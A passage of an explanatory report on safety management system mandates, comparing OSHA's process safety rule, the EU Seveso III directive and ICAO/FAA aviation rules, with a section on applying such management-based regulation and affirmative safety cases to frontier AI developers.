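# Safety management system rules and what they show about a firm's competence

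## What a safety management system mandate is

A safety management system (SMS) is a firm's documented arrangements for finding hazards, controlling them, checking the controls and correcting faults. An SMS mandate is a law or regulation that requires a firm to have such a system and to run it. Chemical plants, airlines, railways and shipping companies in many countries work under such mandates. Regulators wrote them mostly to prevent major accidents such as toxic releases, explosions and airliner crashes, which are rare but cause severe harm. A firm with few everyday injuries, such as falls and cut hands, may still be at high risk of a major accident.

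Definitions of an SMS differ more in wording than in substance. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of safety management systems*, Matthew Thomas's 2012 report for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, lists the usual elements: explicit commitment from management, key safety staff, hazard identification and risk mitigation, investigations and audits, and monitoring of safety performance. *The Investigation of Safety Management Systems and Safety Culture* (2017), by French and Steel of the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, gives a longer list that includes the competence and fitness of staff, dealings with contractors, and the management of organisational as well as technical change. The International Transport Forum's *Safety Management Systems* adds reporting procedures that do not punish the person who reports.

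European chemical law makes the SMS part of the firm's general management. The legal wording, which the European Commission reproduced in its guidance to operators, is that the system should include the structure, responsibilities, practices, procedures, processes and resources for carrying out the site's accident prevention policy. Because the definition includes resources, a firm does not meet it by writing procedures that nobody has the time or budget to follow.

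The same body of law separates hazard from risk. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), the Seveso II Directive, defines a hazard as an intrinsic property of a substance or situation that could cause damage, and risk as the likelihood of a specific effect within a given period or in given circumstances. An SMS acts mostly on risk. A tank of chlorine is the same hazard whoever owns it, but the risk depends on the valves, the maintenance and the people on shift.

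### Design rules, performance rules and management rules

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort regulation by whether government intervenes in a firm's planning, its actions, or the results of those actions for the public. A design rule, which they call "technology-based", specifies the equipment or steps a firm must use. A performance rule specifies the result and leaves the means to the firm. A management rule applies to the firm's planning.

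For a tank of toxic gas, a design rule would prescribe the thickness of the wall and the type of valve, while a performance rule would cap the concentration of gas that workers may breathe. A management rule would require the firm to study how the tank could fail, choose controls, write them down, train its staff in them, and check and correct them. The regulator would prescribe only what the study and the plan must cover.

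A design rule suits an industry in which most firms run similar operations and the technology changes slowly, because the regulator can then work out one good solution for all of them. A performance rule suits a harm that the regulator can measure cheaply. Neither kind of rule suits chemical accidents well. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, applies its process safety management (PSM) rule to plants holding dangerous chemicals above set quantities. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, PSM covered more than 25,000 facilities, from petroleum and pharmaceutical firms to public wastewater works, and no single design could serve them all. Measuring results doesn't work either, because serious accidents are so rare. A plant likely to explode once in fifty years and a plant likely to explode once in five thousand will both report no explosion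 in nearly every year.

Food safety regulators face a milder form of the same difficulty. US meat inspectors long checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results come back. The US Department of Agriculture therefore told processors in 1996 to identify the points in their production where contamination could arise, set a limit for each point, and monitor it. In all these cases the firm knows its process far better than a visiting inspector does, and a management rule puts that knowledge to use. Coglianese and Lazer say government should use this approach, "if nowhere else", where design and performance rules are not feasible.

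A mandate has to cover both planning and carrying out the plans. Let C be the cost to a firm of studying its hazards, and M the net gain from acting on what it finds. Before the study, the firm knows only the expected value, E(M). Without a mandate, it will do the study if E(M) is greater than C, and act on the findings if M turns out to be positive. Some firms need only be required to do the study. Massachusetts requires users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to carry out the plans, and in one survey about 80% of facilities reported that they had implemented at least some of the projects they identified. That figure is self-reported, and it comes from a field where using less of a chemical often saves money. Preventing a rare explosion seldom does, so M is often negative and the firm also needs a penalty for inaction.

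Penalizing firms only for failing to act on what they find would backfire, as Coglianese and Lazer's arithmetic shows. Suppose a study has a 10% chance of revealing a change that saves the firm $1 million. The expected benefit, E(M), is $100,000, so the firm will do the study if it costs less than that. Suppose the study also has a 10% chance of revealing a measure that benefits only the public, which the regulator will force the firm to adopt at a cost of $2 million. E(M) then falls to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off not doing the study. A regulator that enforces the plans must therefore also require the study behind them.

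Safety management mandates are useful where government knows too little to prescribe equipment or measure results, but in those cases regulators may also know too little to recognise good management, as Coglianese and Lazer concede. Firms can follow the required procedures without making a real effort to improve safety. Worse, the hazards that only a firm's own experts could find are often the easiest for it to keep to itself.

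### The accidents behind the rules

A series of disasters prompted the chemical mandates. An explosion at Flixborough in England in 1974 and a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy in 1976 led the European Community to adopt the first Seveso Directive in 1982. In 1984, a release of methyl isocyanate at Bhopal in India killed more than 2,000 people.

After Bhopal, OSHA looked at American producers and users of the same chemical. According to OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the agency's existing standards covered routine daily exposure but not the precautions needed against a large release. In August 1985 a release at Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people. OSHA then ran a programme of special inspections in part of the chemical industry and concluded that inspectors had to examine management systems as well as the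 physical condition of the plant. The programme's report advised against equipment specifications because they "tend to freeze technology" and may reduce employers' own efforts. It recommended "performance-oriented standards" for the overall management of chemical production, which are management rules in Coglianese and Lazer's terms.

In October 1989 an explosion at the Phillips 66 complex in Pasadena, Texas, injured 132 people. OSHA put the deaths at 24 in its 1992 rule and at 23 in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals (§1926.64)* (1996). In the trade press, the Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA Unveils Chemical Process Safety Rules* reported that OSHA began work on the American rule as a result of this accident. OSHA's own chronology starts with Bhopal, so the Phillips explosion more likely sped up a project already under way. OSHA published its proposal in July 1990, twelve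 days after another explosion near Houston killed 17 people. That November, Congress listed the rule's minimum contents in the Clean Air Act Amendments, and OSHA issued the final rule in February 1992.

In the preamble to Seveso II, the Council of the European Union stated that most of the major accidents reported in the Community resulted from "managerial and/or organizational shortcomings", and that the law therefore had to lay down principles for management systems. Each covered site had to have a written major-accident prevention policy (MAPP) and the means, structures and management systems to carry it out. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), or Seveso III, has since replaced that law and keeps the SMS, scaled to the site's hazards and complexity.

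The preamble's finding is a good reason for regulators to look at management, but a weaker reason to expect that a management system prevents accidents. The analysis covered sites that had accidents, and nobody can tell from the accident reports alone whether sites without accidents have the same shortcomings.

Transport regulators adopted the idea more gradually. French and Steel cite an international code for shipping from 1993, a European directive for railways from 2004 and, for aviation, the framework in the Safety Management Manual of the United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). In 2011 the US National Transportation Safety Board argued for the idea too, stating that many of its accident investigations had shown that an SMS or a similar programme could have prevented deaths and injuries. This is an expert judgement made after the event by people who investigate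 only failures, so it has the same limitation as the European finding. By 2012 Australia required SMSs in its aviation, marine and rail rules, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, also has a mandate.

### From a working system to a competent firm

A regulator cannot check every pipe, weld and shift handover at every site, so under all these mandates it checks the organisation that is supposed to control them. It treats a working system as evidence of competence, meaning the firm's ability to find its hazards and keep them under control, including the many that no inspector will look at.

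The reasoning is that a firm that has arrangements satisfying the rule, and follows them, can control its hazards and is therefore unlikely to have a major accident. An inspector can gather direct evidence that the arrangements exist and, with more effort, that the firm follows them. The rest is inference, and it can be wrong even when the inspector's work is faultless, because a firm may carry out every required study on time but do it badly, or comply fully with a poor system. French and Steel draw a related contrast between audits and accident investigations. Most audits measure how far a firm complies with its prescribed system, while a good investigator also considers whether the system itself helped to cause the accident.

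Even strong evidence that a firm is competent leaves open most questions about the product. An inspector who finds that a solvent maker manages its reactors well has learned nothing about whether the solvent harms its buyers. An airline's SMS is evidence of how the airline operates, but much less of whether the manufacturer designed the aircraft soundly.

Lawmakers have tended to treat evidence of an SMS separately from evidence that the plant itself is safe. Seveso II required operators of sites with larger quantities of dangerous substances to submit a safety report to the competent authority, the public body that enforces the directive. In it, operators had to demonstrate that an SMS was in effect and, separately, that the design, construction, operation and maintenance of the installations were adequately safe and reliable. The second demonstration would have been unnecessary if a good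 SMS had been enough to prove that a plant was sound.

American meat regulation has the same split. The Department of Agriculture checks processors' control plans and also tests for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. A good control system may still let a bad batch through, and a bad test result may not be the processor's fault. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department had exceeded its powers with the *Salmonella* standard, because the standard measured, at least in part, contamination already on the raw meat when it reached the plant.

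### Frontier AI developers and affirmative safety

Some scholars want governments to regulate AI firms the way they regulate chemical plants. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules. For instance, a ban on racial variables in training data will not end discrimination if the model can pick up the same pattern from postal codes. Performance tests remain reasonable for narrow tools, such as an AI-assisted car brake, but general-purpose models have too many uses for a uniform test. Coglianese is also an author of the 2003 theory, so this paper extends that theory and does not independently support it. The argument from variety also fits frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, less well than it fits AI as a whole, which includes cancer screening, film recommendations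 and self-driving cars. There are few frontier developers, and their products are similar. The stronger reasons for applying a management rule to them are that the technology changes fast and that the most important harms are hard to measure.

A separate proposal, *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024), would put the burden of proof on companies building high-risk AI. Before going ahead, a company would have to show that its activities keep risks below limits set by a regulator. Seveso II placed a similar burden on operators, who had to be ready to prove to the authority at any time that they had taken all the measures the directive required. The idea of numerical limits comes from fields such as nuclear power, where reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. As an illustration, *Affirmative safety* suggests a limit of 1 in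 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and the same for a widespread loss of control over AI systems. It does not give a period for these figures, so a regulator would have to decide whether the limits apply per year, per model or per company before anyone could test a claim against them.

Much of the evidence they have in mind is technical: how a model behaves under testing, what researchers can learn about its internal workings, and how the developer trained it. They also include evidence about the organisation, because the developer has to prove a claim about the company's activities, and the model is only one part of those. A model that behaves well in its developer's hands becomes dangerous if a thief copies its weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, so the case should cover information security. Because risks may appear suddenly, it should also cover emergency response,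 including a way to alert government officials and withdraw a model.

Some of this already appears in frontier safety frameworks, developers' published policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. In the 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic committed not to develop models above a certain level of danger until its security made theft by non-state attackers unlikely.

The remaining organisational item is safety culture, meaning how seriously an institution and its staff treat safety. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a developer might have to score high enough in an independent assessment modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's reviews of nuclear plants, which combine site visits, documents, interviews and surveys. Of these methods, surveys are the most doubtful. In a 2009 study of offshore workers cited by French and Steel, a questionnaire given before an accident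 failed to detect safety problems that came to light afterwards.

An SMS mandate for frontier developers would produce this organisational evidence but little technical evidence. The chemical industry can tolerate that gap because its engineers understand most of the reactions they manage, and outside standards exist for the vessels and valves. Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that research into how AI models work internally had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. A developer could therefore secure its model weights, rehearse for emergencies and score well on safety culture without being able to predict what its model will do.

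## Chemical plants under OSHA and Seveso III

OSHA requires American chemical plants to document that their vessels and valves meet standards set by outside bodies, which gives those standards legal force. Most of OSHA's process safety management (PSM) rule, though, applies to management, and many of its duties have deadlines. Seveso III imposes similar duties with fewer deadlines, and it also protects people outside the plant.

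### Which plants PSM covers

A firm falls under OSHA's rule if one of its processes involves a listed toxic or reactive chemical at or above a threshold quantity, according to the text in force in August 2026 (*Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, in eCFR, the government's online code of regulations). The list has more than 100 entries, with thresholds from 100 pounds for phosgene to 15,000 pounds for methyl chloride. The threshold is 1,500 pounds for chlorine and 250 pounds for methyl isocyanate, the chemical that escaped at Bhopal.

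A process also falls under the rule if it involves 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas in one location, or of a liquid that gives off ignitable vapour below 100 °F. This threshold does not apply to fuel that is only burned at the workplace, such as propane for heating, or to flammable liquid in tanks at roughly atmospheric pressure that stays below its boiling point without refrigeration. A depot with millions of pounds of gasoline can therefore be outside the rule. OSHA also exempts retail facilities, the drilling and servicing of oil and gas wells, and remote sites where nobody normally works.

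A firm cannot avoid the threshold by splitting 2,000 pounds of chlorine between two neighbouring tanks, because vessels count as a single process if they are connected or close enough for one release to involve both. It can avoid the rule by keeping less chlorine. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* suggests that small firms do this, or store the chemical in several places far enough apart that a release in one will not cause a release in another. The threshold gives these firms a reason to reduce the hazard, which none of the fourteen elements requires them to do.

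### The fourteen elements

A covered firm must complete a written file of process safety information on its chemicals, technology and equipment before it analyses any hazards. The file includes the effects of mixing materials by mistake, the maximum intended inventory, and safe upper and lower limits for temperature, pressure and flow.

The process hazard analysis, which builds on that file, is a structured team study of what could go wrong and which controls prevent it. OSHA permits six named methods or an appropriate equivalent. The simplest are a what-if session, a checklist, and a combination of the two. In a hazard and operability study, the team goes through the plant section by section and considers deviations such as too much flow or too little pressure. Failure mode and effects analysis traces the consequences of one part failing, and a fault tree traces an accident back to its causes.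 OSHA advises in its guidelines that a checklist works well for a stable process but may miss recent changes.

Whatever the method, the team needs expertise in engineering and operations, an employee with experience of the process being analyzed, and someone who knows the method. It must consider earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic, the siting of the facility, human factors, and what happens if the controls fail. The firm then has to resolve the team's recommendations, record how it did so, and have a qualified team update and revalidate the analysis at least every five years. The evaluation of harm need only be qualitative, so a plant can comply without estimating how often a reactor might explode or keeping that frequency below a limit, whereas designers of nuclear reactors must do both.

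The employee participation element requires the firm to have a written plan for consulting workers and to give them access to the hazard analyses. The trade secrets element requires it to share information, even if commercially secret, with the people who need it to compile process safety information, analyse hazards, write procedures, investigate incidents, plan for emergencies and audit compliance. The firm may make them sign confidentiality agreements.

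The firm must have written operating procedures for every phase of operation, including startup, temporary operations and emergency shutdown, and must certify each year that they are current and accurate. It must train employees before they operate a newly assigned process, give them refresher training at least every three years, and record how it checked that they understood. When it hires contractors for maintenance, renovation or specialty work, it must evaluate their safety record, tell them about the hazards and periodically review their performance. Hot work, meaning welding, cutting and anything else that makes sparks, requires a permit on or near a covered process.

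Mechanical integrity, the maintenance element, requires the firm to inspect and test pressure vessels, tanks, piping, relief devices, emergency shutdown systems, controls and pumps under written procedures, and to document each test. The firm must correct equipment found outside acceptable limits before further use, or promptly and safely if it takes interim measures. New facilities and significant modifications also require a pre-startup safety review. Before any hazardous chemical enters the process, the firm must confirm that the construction matches the design, adequate procedures are in place and the operators have completed their training.

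Management of change applies to everything except a "replacement in kind", a new part that satisfies the existing design specification. Before any other change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the firm has to settle five points:

1. the technical basis for the change;
2. its impact on safety and health;
3. the modifications it requires to operating procedures;
4. the time period necessary for it;
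5. the authorisation it requires.

Under OSHA's guidelines, a plant that makes even so small a change as replacing a steel valve with a brass one needs to evaluate whether its operating procedures must change too.

The last three elements cover incidents, emergencies and audits. The firm must start investigating within 48 hours any event that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release, and keep the report for five years. Its emergency plan must cover the entire plant and include procedures for small releases. At least every three years, the firm must certify that it has audited its compliance, and it must document that it has corrected any deficiencies found. At least one auditor has to know the process, but none has to come from outside the firm.

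Some of these duties are easy to judge, such as revalidating the analysis within five years. The rule is strictest about timing and paperwork. Other duties depend on words such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "promptly", which leave more room for argument.

### Good engineering practice as a legal yardstick

OSHA holds equipment to a firmer standard than "adequate". The firm must document that its equipment complies with recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices (RAGAGEP). Its inspection and testing procedures must follow those practices too. It must test as often as those practices and the manufacturer's recommendations call for, and more often if its own experience shows the need. If it built equipment to a code that is no longer in use, it must determine and document that the equipment is still safe.

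The rule doesn't define the phrase or list the codes. OSHA's guidelines name the main publishers, including the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, the American Petroleum Institute and the National Fire Protection Association. OSHA also accepts recognised technical reports, such as the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' reports on vents that must release liquid and vapour together.

This arrangement suits OSHA, which wanted to avoid writing its own equipment specifications. Specialists revise the codes as knowledge improves, so a firm that buys a new vessel has to satisfy current practice without OSHA rewriting the regulation. The codes also give inspectors a benchmark other than the firm's own opinion.

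When the rule was 24 years old, Galassi (2016), in *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement*, told OSHA's regional administrators that enforcement work, including a special programme of refinery inspections, and requests from the field had revealed the need for guidance on applying the benchmark. His memorandum replaced one from June 2015, which OSHA Law Blog's *Eight Tips for Addressing OSHA's New Enforcement Guidance on RAGAGEP* (2015) had explained to employers. Under the 2015 memorandum, a code provision that uses "shall" or "must" is a requirement. A provision that uses "should" describes one acceptable approach, and a firm that does something else must be ready to explain why its method protects employees at least as well. Inspectors would look for that explanation in documents such as the hazard analysis and the management-of-change records. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA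 issues memorandum on Process Safety Management*, the 2016 version clarified wording without significant changes, so the distinction between "shall" and "should" probably survived.

Suppose a code states that a vessel "shall" have a relief valve and that the owner "should" test the valve every year. A plant without the valve is in breach, but one that tests it every two years may be compliant if its engineers can show from the valve's history that this is safe enough.

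The yardstick has two weaknesses. First, the American Petroleum Institute is the oil industry's trade association, so refiners help to write the standards that OSHA then applies to them. Second, the yardstick covers only the design, maintenance and testing of equipment. OSHA prescribes the permitted methods and the make-up of the team for a hazard analysis, but it has no outside standard for how good the analysis must be. Inspectors therefore have a better benchmark for a firm's equipment than for its judgement.

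### Seveso III: two tiers and a safety report

Seveso III applies to establishments, meaning whole sites under one operator, and adds up the quantities of dangerous substances on each site. Each substance has a lower and an upper threshold. For technical-grade ammonium nitrate, a site enters the lower tier at 350 tonnes and the upper tier at 2,500. The European Commission counted 11,059 covered establishments in the 27 member states in 2022, about a third of them in Germany. On average, 43% were upper-tier and 57% lower-tier.

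Under Article 8 of Seveso III, an operator's major-accident prevention policy (MAPP) must set out its aims and principles of action, the role and responsibility of management, and a commitment to keep improving the control of major-accident hazards. The operator must review the policy at least every five years. An upper-tier site must implement it through a safety management system (SMS) that follows Annex III. A lower-tier site may use "other appropriate means, structures and management systems" as long as it takes the principles of Annex III into account. More than half of the sites covered by the directive are lower-tier and can therefore comply without a full SMS.

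In Annex III the European Union lists seven matters that the system must address:

1. organisation and personnel, including roles at all levels, training, and the involvement of employees and subcontractors;
2. identification and evaluation of major hazards, with an assessment of their likelihood and severity;
3. operational control, including maintenance, alarm management, ageing equipment and corrosion;
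4. management of change;
5. planning for emergencies, including tests of the plans and training for everyone on site;
6. monitoring of performance, including reports and investigations of near misses;
7. audit and review.

Most of this has a counterpart in PSM, but the emphasis differs. Seveso III requires operators to assess likelihood as well as severity, and to check continuously whether they are meeting their own policy's objectives. Senior management must review and update the system, whereas the PSM rule gives executives no specific role. However, Annex III does not require hot work permits or list approved methods for hazard analysis. It also sets no fixed interval for training, and requires only that audits be "periodic".

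Operators of upper-tier sites must also write a safety report, which has five purposes under Article 10. Two carry over from Seveso II: to show that the SMS works and, separately, that the installations are sound. The operator must also show that it has identified possible accident scenarios and taken the necessary measures, show that it has drawn up internal emergency plans, and give the authority enough information to decide what may be built near the site. Under Annex II, the report covers the management system, the site's surroundings, the installation, the analysis of accident risks and the measures that would limit the damage. It must name the organisations that helped to prepare it, so a reader can tell whether consultants did much of the work. The operator must review it at least every five years, after a major accident, and whenever new facts or technical knowledge justify it.

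The SMS has to be proportionate to the site, so a warehouse that stores one flammable liquid and a refinery with dozens of linked units should not have the same paperwork. PSM applies this idea more narrowly. The hazard analysis must suit the complexity of the process, and OSHA expects small businesses to use simpler methods, but the annual certification and the three-year audit apply to everyone.

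Proportionality spares simple sites much unnecessary work, but it also makes a breach harder to prove. If a plant's last audit was four years ago, an OSHA inspector has found a violation, while a European inspector has to argue that four years is too long for that site, which the operator may know better than the inspector does.

| | OSHA PSM | Seveso III |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Processes with a listed chemical at or above its threshold, or with 10,000 pounds of flammables, subject to exclusions | Whole sites with dangerous substances above set quantities, in a lower and an upper tier |
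| What the firm writes | Process safety information, hazard analyses, operating procedures, change procedures, training records, investigation and audit reports | A MAPP at every site; an SMS under Annex III and a safety report at upper-tier sites |
| How often it renews them | Procedures certified yearly; refresher training and audits every three years; hazard analysis every five | MAPP and safety report at least every five years; audits "periodic" |
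| Whom the duty protects | Workers | Workers, the public and the environment |

The last row follows from the definitions. OSHA defines a catastrophic release by the danger to "employees in the workplace", and the hazard analysis has to evaluate effects on employees only. Preventing explosions also protects an American plant's neighbours, but their protection is the responsibility of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1996 the EPA based the strictest part of its own risk management rule on PSM, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026). A large American plant may therefore be subject to two rules, while a European one is subject to a single directive.

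### A new catalyst under both systems

An imaginary American plant makes a resin in a heated reactor containing 30,000 pounds of flammable solvent. Each batch takes six hours and gives off 6,000 megajoules of heat, an average of 1,000 an hour. The cooling system can remove 1,500 an hour. A supplier offers a catalyst that would cut the batch time to three hours.

Someone at the plant must first decide whether the change is a replacement in kind. The old catalyst from a new supplier, made to the same specification, would be one, and the management-of-change element would not apply. The faster catalyst does not meet the old specification, so the firm must settle the five points. For the technical basis, it has the supplier's data and perhaps a laboratory trial. For safety and health, an engineer should notice that the reaction would now release the same 6,000 megajoules in three hours, or 2,000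 an hour, which is 500 more than the cooling system can remove. The surplus heat would warm the mixture and speed up the reaction, and the pressure might rise faster than the relief valve could vent it.

The firm could respond by feeding the ingredients more slowly, which would require new operating procedures, or by adding cooling. It would also decide whether the change is a two-month trial or permanent, and who must approve it. It must then update the process safety information, including the process chemistry, the safe temperature limits and the design basis of the relief system. Because of that update, it must also carry out a pre-startup safety review. Before startup, the firm must inform and train the operators, and any maintenance staff and contractors whose work the change affects.

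Only new facilities need a full process hazard analysis before startup. A modified facility need only have met the management-of-change requirements. The plant must address the catalyst's effect on safety, but it does not have to assemble a qualified team or use one of the approved methods until the next five-year revalidation. A firm could therefore complete the file by writing "no significant impact" in the space for safety and health and getting the signature, though a careful firm would hold a small hazard and operability study anyway.

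The same reactor on an upper-tier site in Europe would come under Seveso III. Annex III requires procedures for planning modifications but does not list points to settle, so the operator decides what its engineers must consider. The main difference is Article 11, which covers modifications that could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards. If the catalyst change is one of these, the operator must review the MAPP, the SMS and the safety report, update them where necessary, and tell the authority about the updates before making the change. The operator would probably add the runaway reaction to the safety report as a new scenario, and would have to show what prevents it. PSM does not require an American firm to inform OSHA in advance.

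That outside reader helps only if the operator recognises the change as significant. An engineer who overlooks the extra heat will see no reason to notify anyone. Under both systems the firm makes the first classification itself, and a mistake at that point can bypass the safeguards that would have caught it.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

OSHA has been considering a revision of PSM for more than a decade. In its *Process Safety Management Rulemaking*, OSHA describes the standard as effective but acknowledges that major incidents have continued. It asked the public for information after a presidential order in August 2013, convened a panel on small businesses in 2016, and held a stakeholder meeting in October 2022, but it has not issued a proposed rule.

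OSHA is unlikely to do so soon. It moved the project to its long-term actions in September 2025 (J. J. Keller, *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda*, 2025), and the agenda published on 3 July 2026 kept it there. That category means the agency expects no new regulatory action within twelve months, according to Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026* (2026). The firm links the agenda to a presidential order to eliminate ten regulations for each new one. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, still wants change. In February it kept process safety management on its list of critical safety issues and added contractor safety under it (Messer, *Board Action Report*, 2026).

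The EPA's companion rule, which protects the public, is less settled. The agency strengthened it in 2017, adding outside audits in some circumstances, then rescinded much of that in 2019, and the Biden administration rewrote it again. EPA (2026) proposes to bring it back into line with PSM, arguing that no specific data show that the additional duties reduce accidental releases. The comment period closed in April, and the agency expected to finish the rule late in the year.

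Seveso III has applied since June 2015. The Commission reported in September 2025 that sites across Europe were operating more safely. SAFTENG's *Seveso Directive Anniversary* (2026) reported that, fifty years after the accident at Seveso, the Commission reaffirmed its commitment to the directive and identified cybersecurity and the energy transition as emerging risks.

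## Aviation under ICAO and the FAA

Aviation regulators decide which firms need a safety management system (SMS) by the kind of work they do, such as carrying passengers for payment or building aircraft. They can't go by the quantity of chemicals a firm holds, because the main hazard is flight itself. The requirement starts with an international standard that binds governments, and each government then writes its own rule for firms.

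### How Annex 19 reaches a firm

Annex 19 to the 1944 Chicago Convention on international civil aviation covers safety management. The council of ICAO, the UN's aviation body, adopted it in 2013, mainly by gathering provisions from other annexes. It contains standards, worded with "shall", and recommended practices, worded with "should". According to ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), a state whose rules differ from a standard must notify ICAO, even if its own rule is stricter. ICAO describes standards as conditionally binding, because a state that has notified a difference is not bound on that point. ICAO has also audited states' oversight of aviation safety since 1999, according to its *Safety Management*.

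Under Annex 19, states must require an SMS of the following organisations:

- airlines and helicopter operators that fly internationally for payment;
- the maintenance firms that serve them;
- designers and manufacturers of aircraft, engines and propellers;
- air traffic services;
- certified aerodromes;
- training organisations whose work exposes them to the risks of flying.

When Amendment 2 to Annex 19 becomes applicable on 26 November 2026, the safety management system requirement will extend to drone operators certified for international flights, the maintenance firms that serve them and certified heliports. The amendment took effect in November 2025, and Dandy Booksellers' *Annex 19* dates the third edition to the same month. States have until 26 November 2026 to bring their rules into line, so the second edition, from 2016, is still the operative text in October 2026.

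The United States implements Annex 19 through Part 5 of its aviation regulations (14 CFR Part 5). When the FAA extended Part 5, some commenters feared that firms flying abroad would need two systems. In the preamble to its final rule, *Safety Management Systems* (2024), the FAA replied that Annex 19 does not apply to firms directly. The FAA also said that any American firm that complies with Part 5 complies with Annex 19, because Part 5 contains all the elements of ICAO's framework.

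The FAA requires fewer firms to have a safety management system (SMS) than ICAO does. ICAO's Annex 19 covers maintenance firms, while the FAA leaves American repair stations to a voluntary programme, which had 24 of them in October 2023. European regulators may close part of this gap. The FAA's *Part 5 FAQ* (2025) describes a draft change to the aviation safety agreement between the European Union and the United States that would require American repair stations with European approval to have an SMS. Membership of the FAA's voluntary programme would count.

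### Who must have an SMS under Part 5

In 2009 the FAA considered requiring most kinds of certified aviation businesses to have an SMS. In 2010 Congress ordered the agency to require one for airlines and set a deadline, and the agency postponed the requirement for other businesses. The FAA issued Part 5 for airlines in January 2015, and by 2018 every airline had an SMS that the agency accepted. A separate rule in 2023 covered the larger airports and some other airports.

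The April 2024 rule extended the SMS requirement to commuter and charter operators, air tour operators and certain manufacturers. It took effect on 28 May 2024 and gave these firms 36 months to put an SMS in place. The FAA had proposed 24 months for charter and tour operators but accepted that they needed longer. In June 2025 it was still telling them to meet Part 5 and declare compliance by 28 May 2027. If that date holds, they have less than eight months left.

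Part 5 applies to an air tour operator however few flights it sells, whereas a chemical plant can avoid PSM by keeping smaller quantities of hazardous chemicals on site. Several commenters wanted an exemption for firms with fewer than 100 flights a year or fewer than five employees. The FAA refused, arguing that the public expects safe carriage from anyone who flies for hire.

It made exceptions only for operators whose single pilot does everything needed to fly safely, from refuelling to arranging maintenance. Such a pilot need not appoint safety managers or run a reporting system in which the pilot would send and receive every report. An operator with one pilot and several other employees gets no exceptions.

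Defining scope by activity also creates arbitrary boundaries. The National Transportation Safety Board wanted the FAA to include all paid passenger flights, but some operate under other rules and remain outside Part 5. Within a covered firm, Part 5 applies only to activities that directly affect aviation safety. The charter company Phoenix Air Group pointed out that its own SMS treats a puddle of oil on the hangar floor as a hazard, although Part 5 does not. PSM has nearly the opposite emphasis, since it focuses on workers.

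### The four components

Annex 19 and Part 5 divide an SMS into four components: safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion.

Under Annex 19, a firm's written safety policy must promise the necessary resources, explain how staff report hazards, and state what behaviour is unacceptable. The accountable executive, the named senior person who answers for the SMS, must sign it. A firm may hire a contractor to design its SMS and run parts of it, but the executive cannot delegate responsibility for it. The Small UAV Coalition asked why one person had to perform all the executive's functions when a company's finance or personnel chief might be better suited to some of them, but the FAA kept the requirement. If a firm could divide the role, its finance chief could refuse to fund a repair and a colleague would be responsible for the result.

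Since 2024 the policy must also include a code of ethics making clear that safety is the organisation's highest priority. Congress required this only of manufacturers, but the FAA applied it to every firm under Part 5 to avoid implying that some could put safety second. The National Business Aviation Association objected that a company's highest priority is to stay in business by maximising profit, balanced against appropriate control of risk.

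The FAA answered that safety "must not be compromised" when it conflicts with other considerations. It also said that the code creates no new standard of care, and that firms should reduce risk to acceptable levels because they cannot eliminate it. These positions are hard to reconcile, since any firm that flies accepts some risk for the sake of its business. The code is probably useful mainly as something employees can cite when a manager presses them to fly.

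Safety risk management begins when the firm learns of a hazard, which Part 5 defines as a condition or object that "could foreseeably cause or contribute to" an incident or accident. ICAO's definition has "with the potential to" where the FAA has "foreseeably". The FAA rejected ICAO's wording as too open-ended, because almost anything has some potential to contribute to an accident. The firm then works through four steps:

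1. It analyses the part of its operation in which the hazard arises, including the points where it depends on other organisations.
2. It estimates how severe the consequences could be and how likely they are.
3. It decides whether that risk is acceptable.
4. If the risk is unacceptable, it designs a control and judges whether the remaining risk would be acceptable.

Safety assurance covers what happens after a control is in place. The firm monitors its operations to see whether its controls work, investigates incidents and accidents, and runs a confidential channel for employees' reports. Anything new it finds goes back into risk management. Annex 19 also puts management of change under safety assurance. A firm must have a process for identifying changes that may affect risk, but there is no equivalent of the five points a chemical plant must settle before each change.

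Safety promotion consists of training and communication. Staff must be competent in their SMS duties, and Annex 19 requires the firm to explain to them why it takes safety actions or changes procedures.

The firm must document its policy and procedures and keep records of what the system produces. It must keep the results of risk management for as long as the related risk control remains relevant to the operation, which could be decades, and its communications with other firms about hazards for at least 24 months. Canada's regulator warned that 24 months was too short to reveal trends. The FAA replied that this minimum applies only to the messages, and that the firm must keep its analysis of the hazard for as long as the control remains relevant.

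### An unmarked power line

To show small firms how little paperwork this could involve, the FAA described an imaginary air tour company with two helicopters and four pilots. The company flies within 25 nautical miles of its home airport. One of its pilots returns from a tour and reports an unmarked power line across a canyon on the route.

| Component | What the company does | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
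| Safety policy (already in place) | The owner signs the policy and posts it in the office | One page, ending "If you see something unsafe, say something" |
| Risk management: analysis | Finds the line's position and height relative to the flight path; learns from the power company that it is half an inch thick and that nobody knows when markers will arrive | Notes in a notebook or digital file |
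| Risk management: assessment | Judges a collision catastrophic and, on the present route, likely; a risk matrix makes the risk unacceptable | The rating and the reasons for it |
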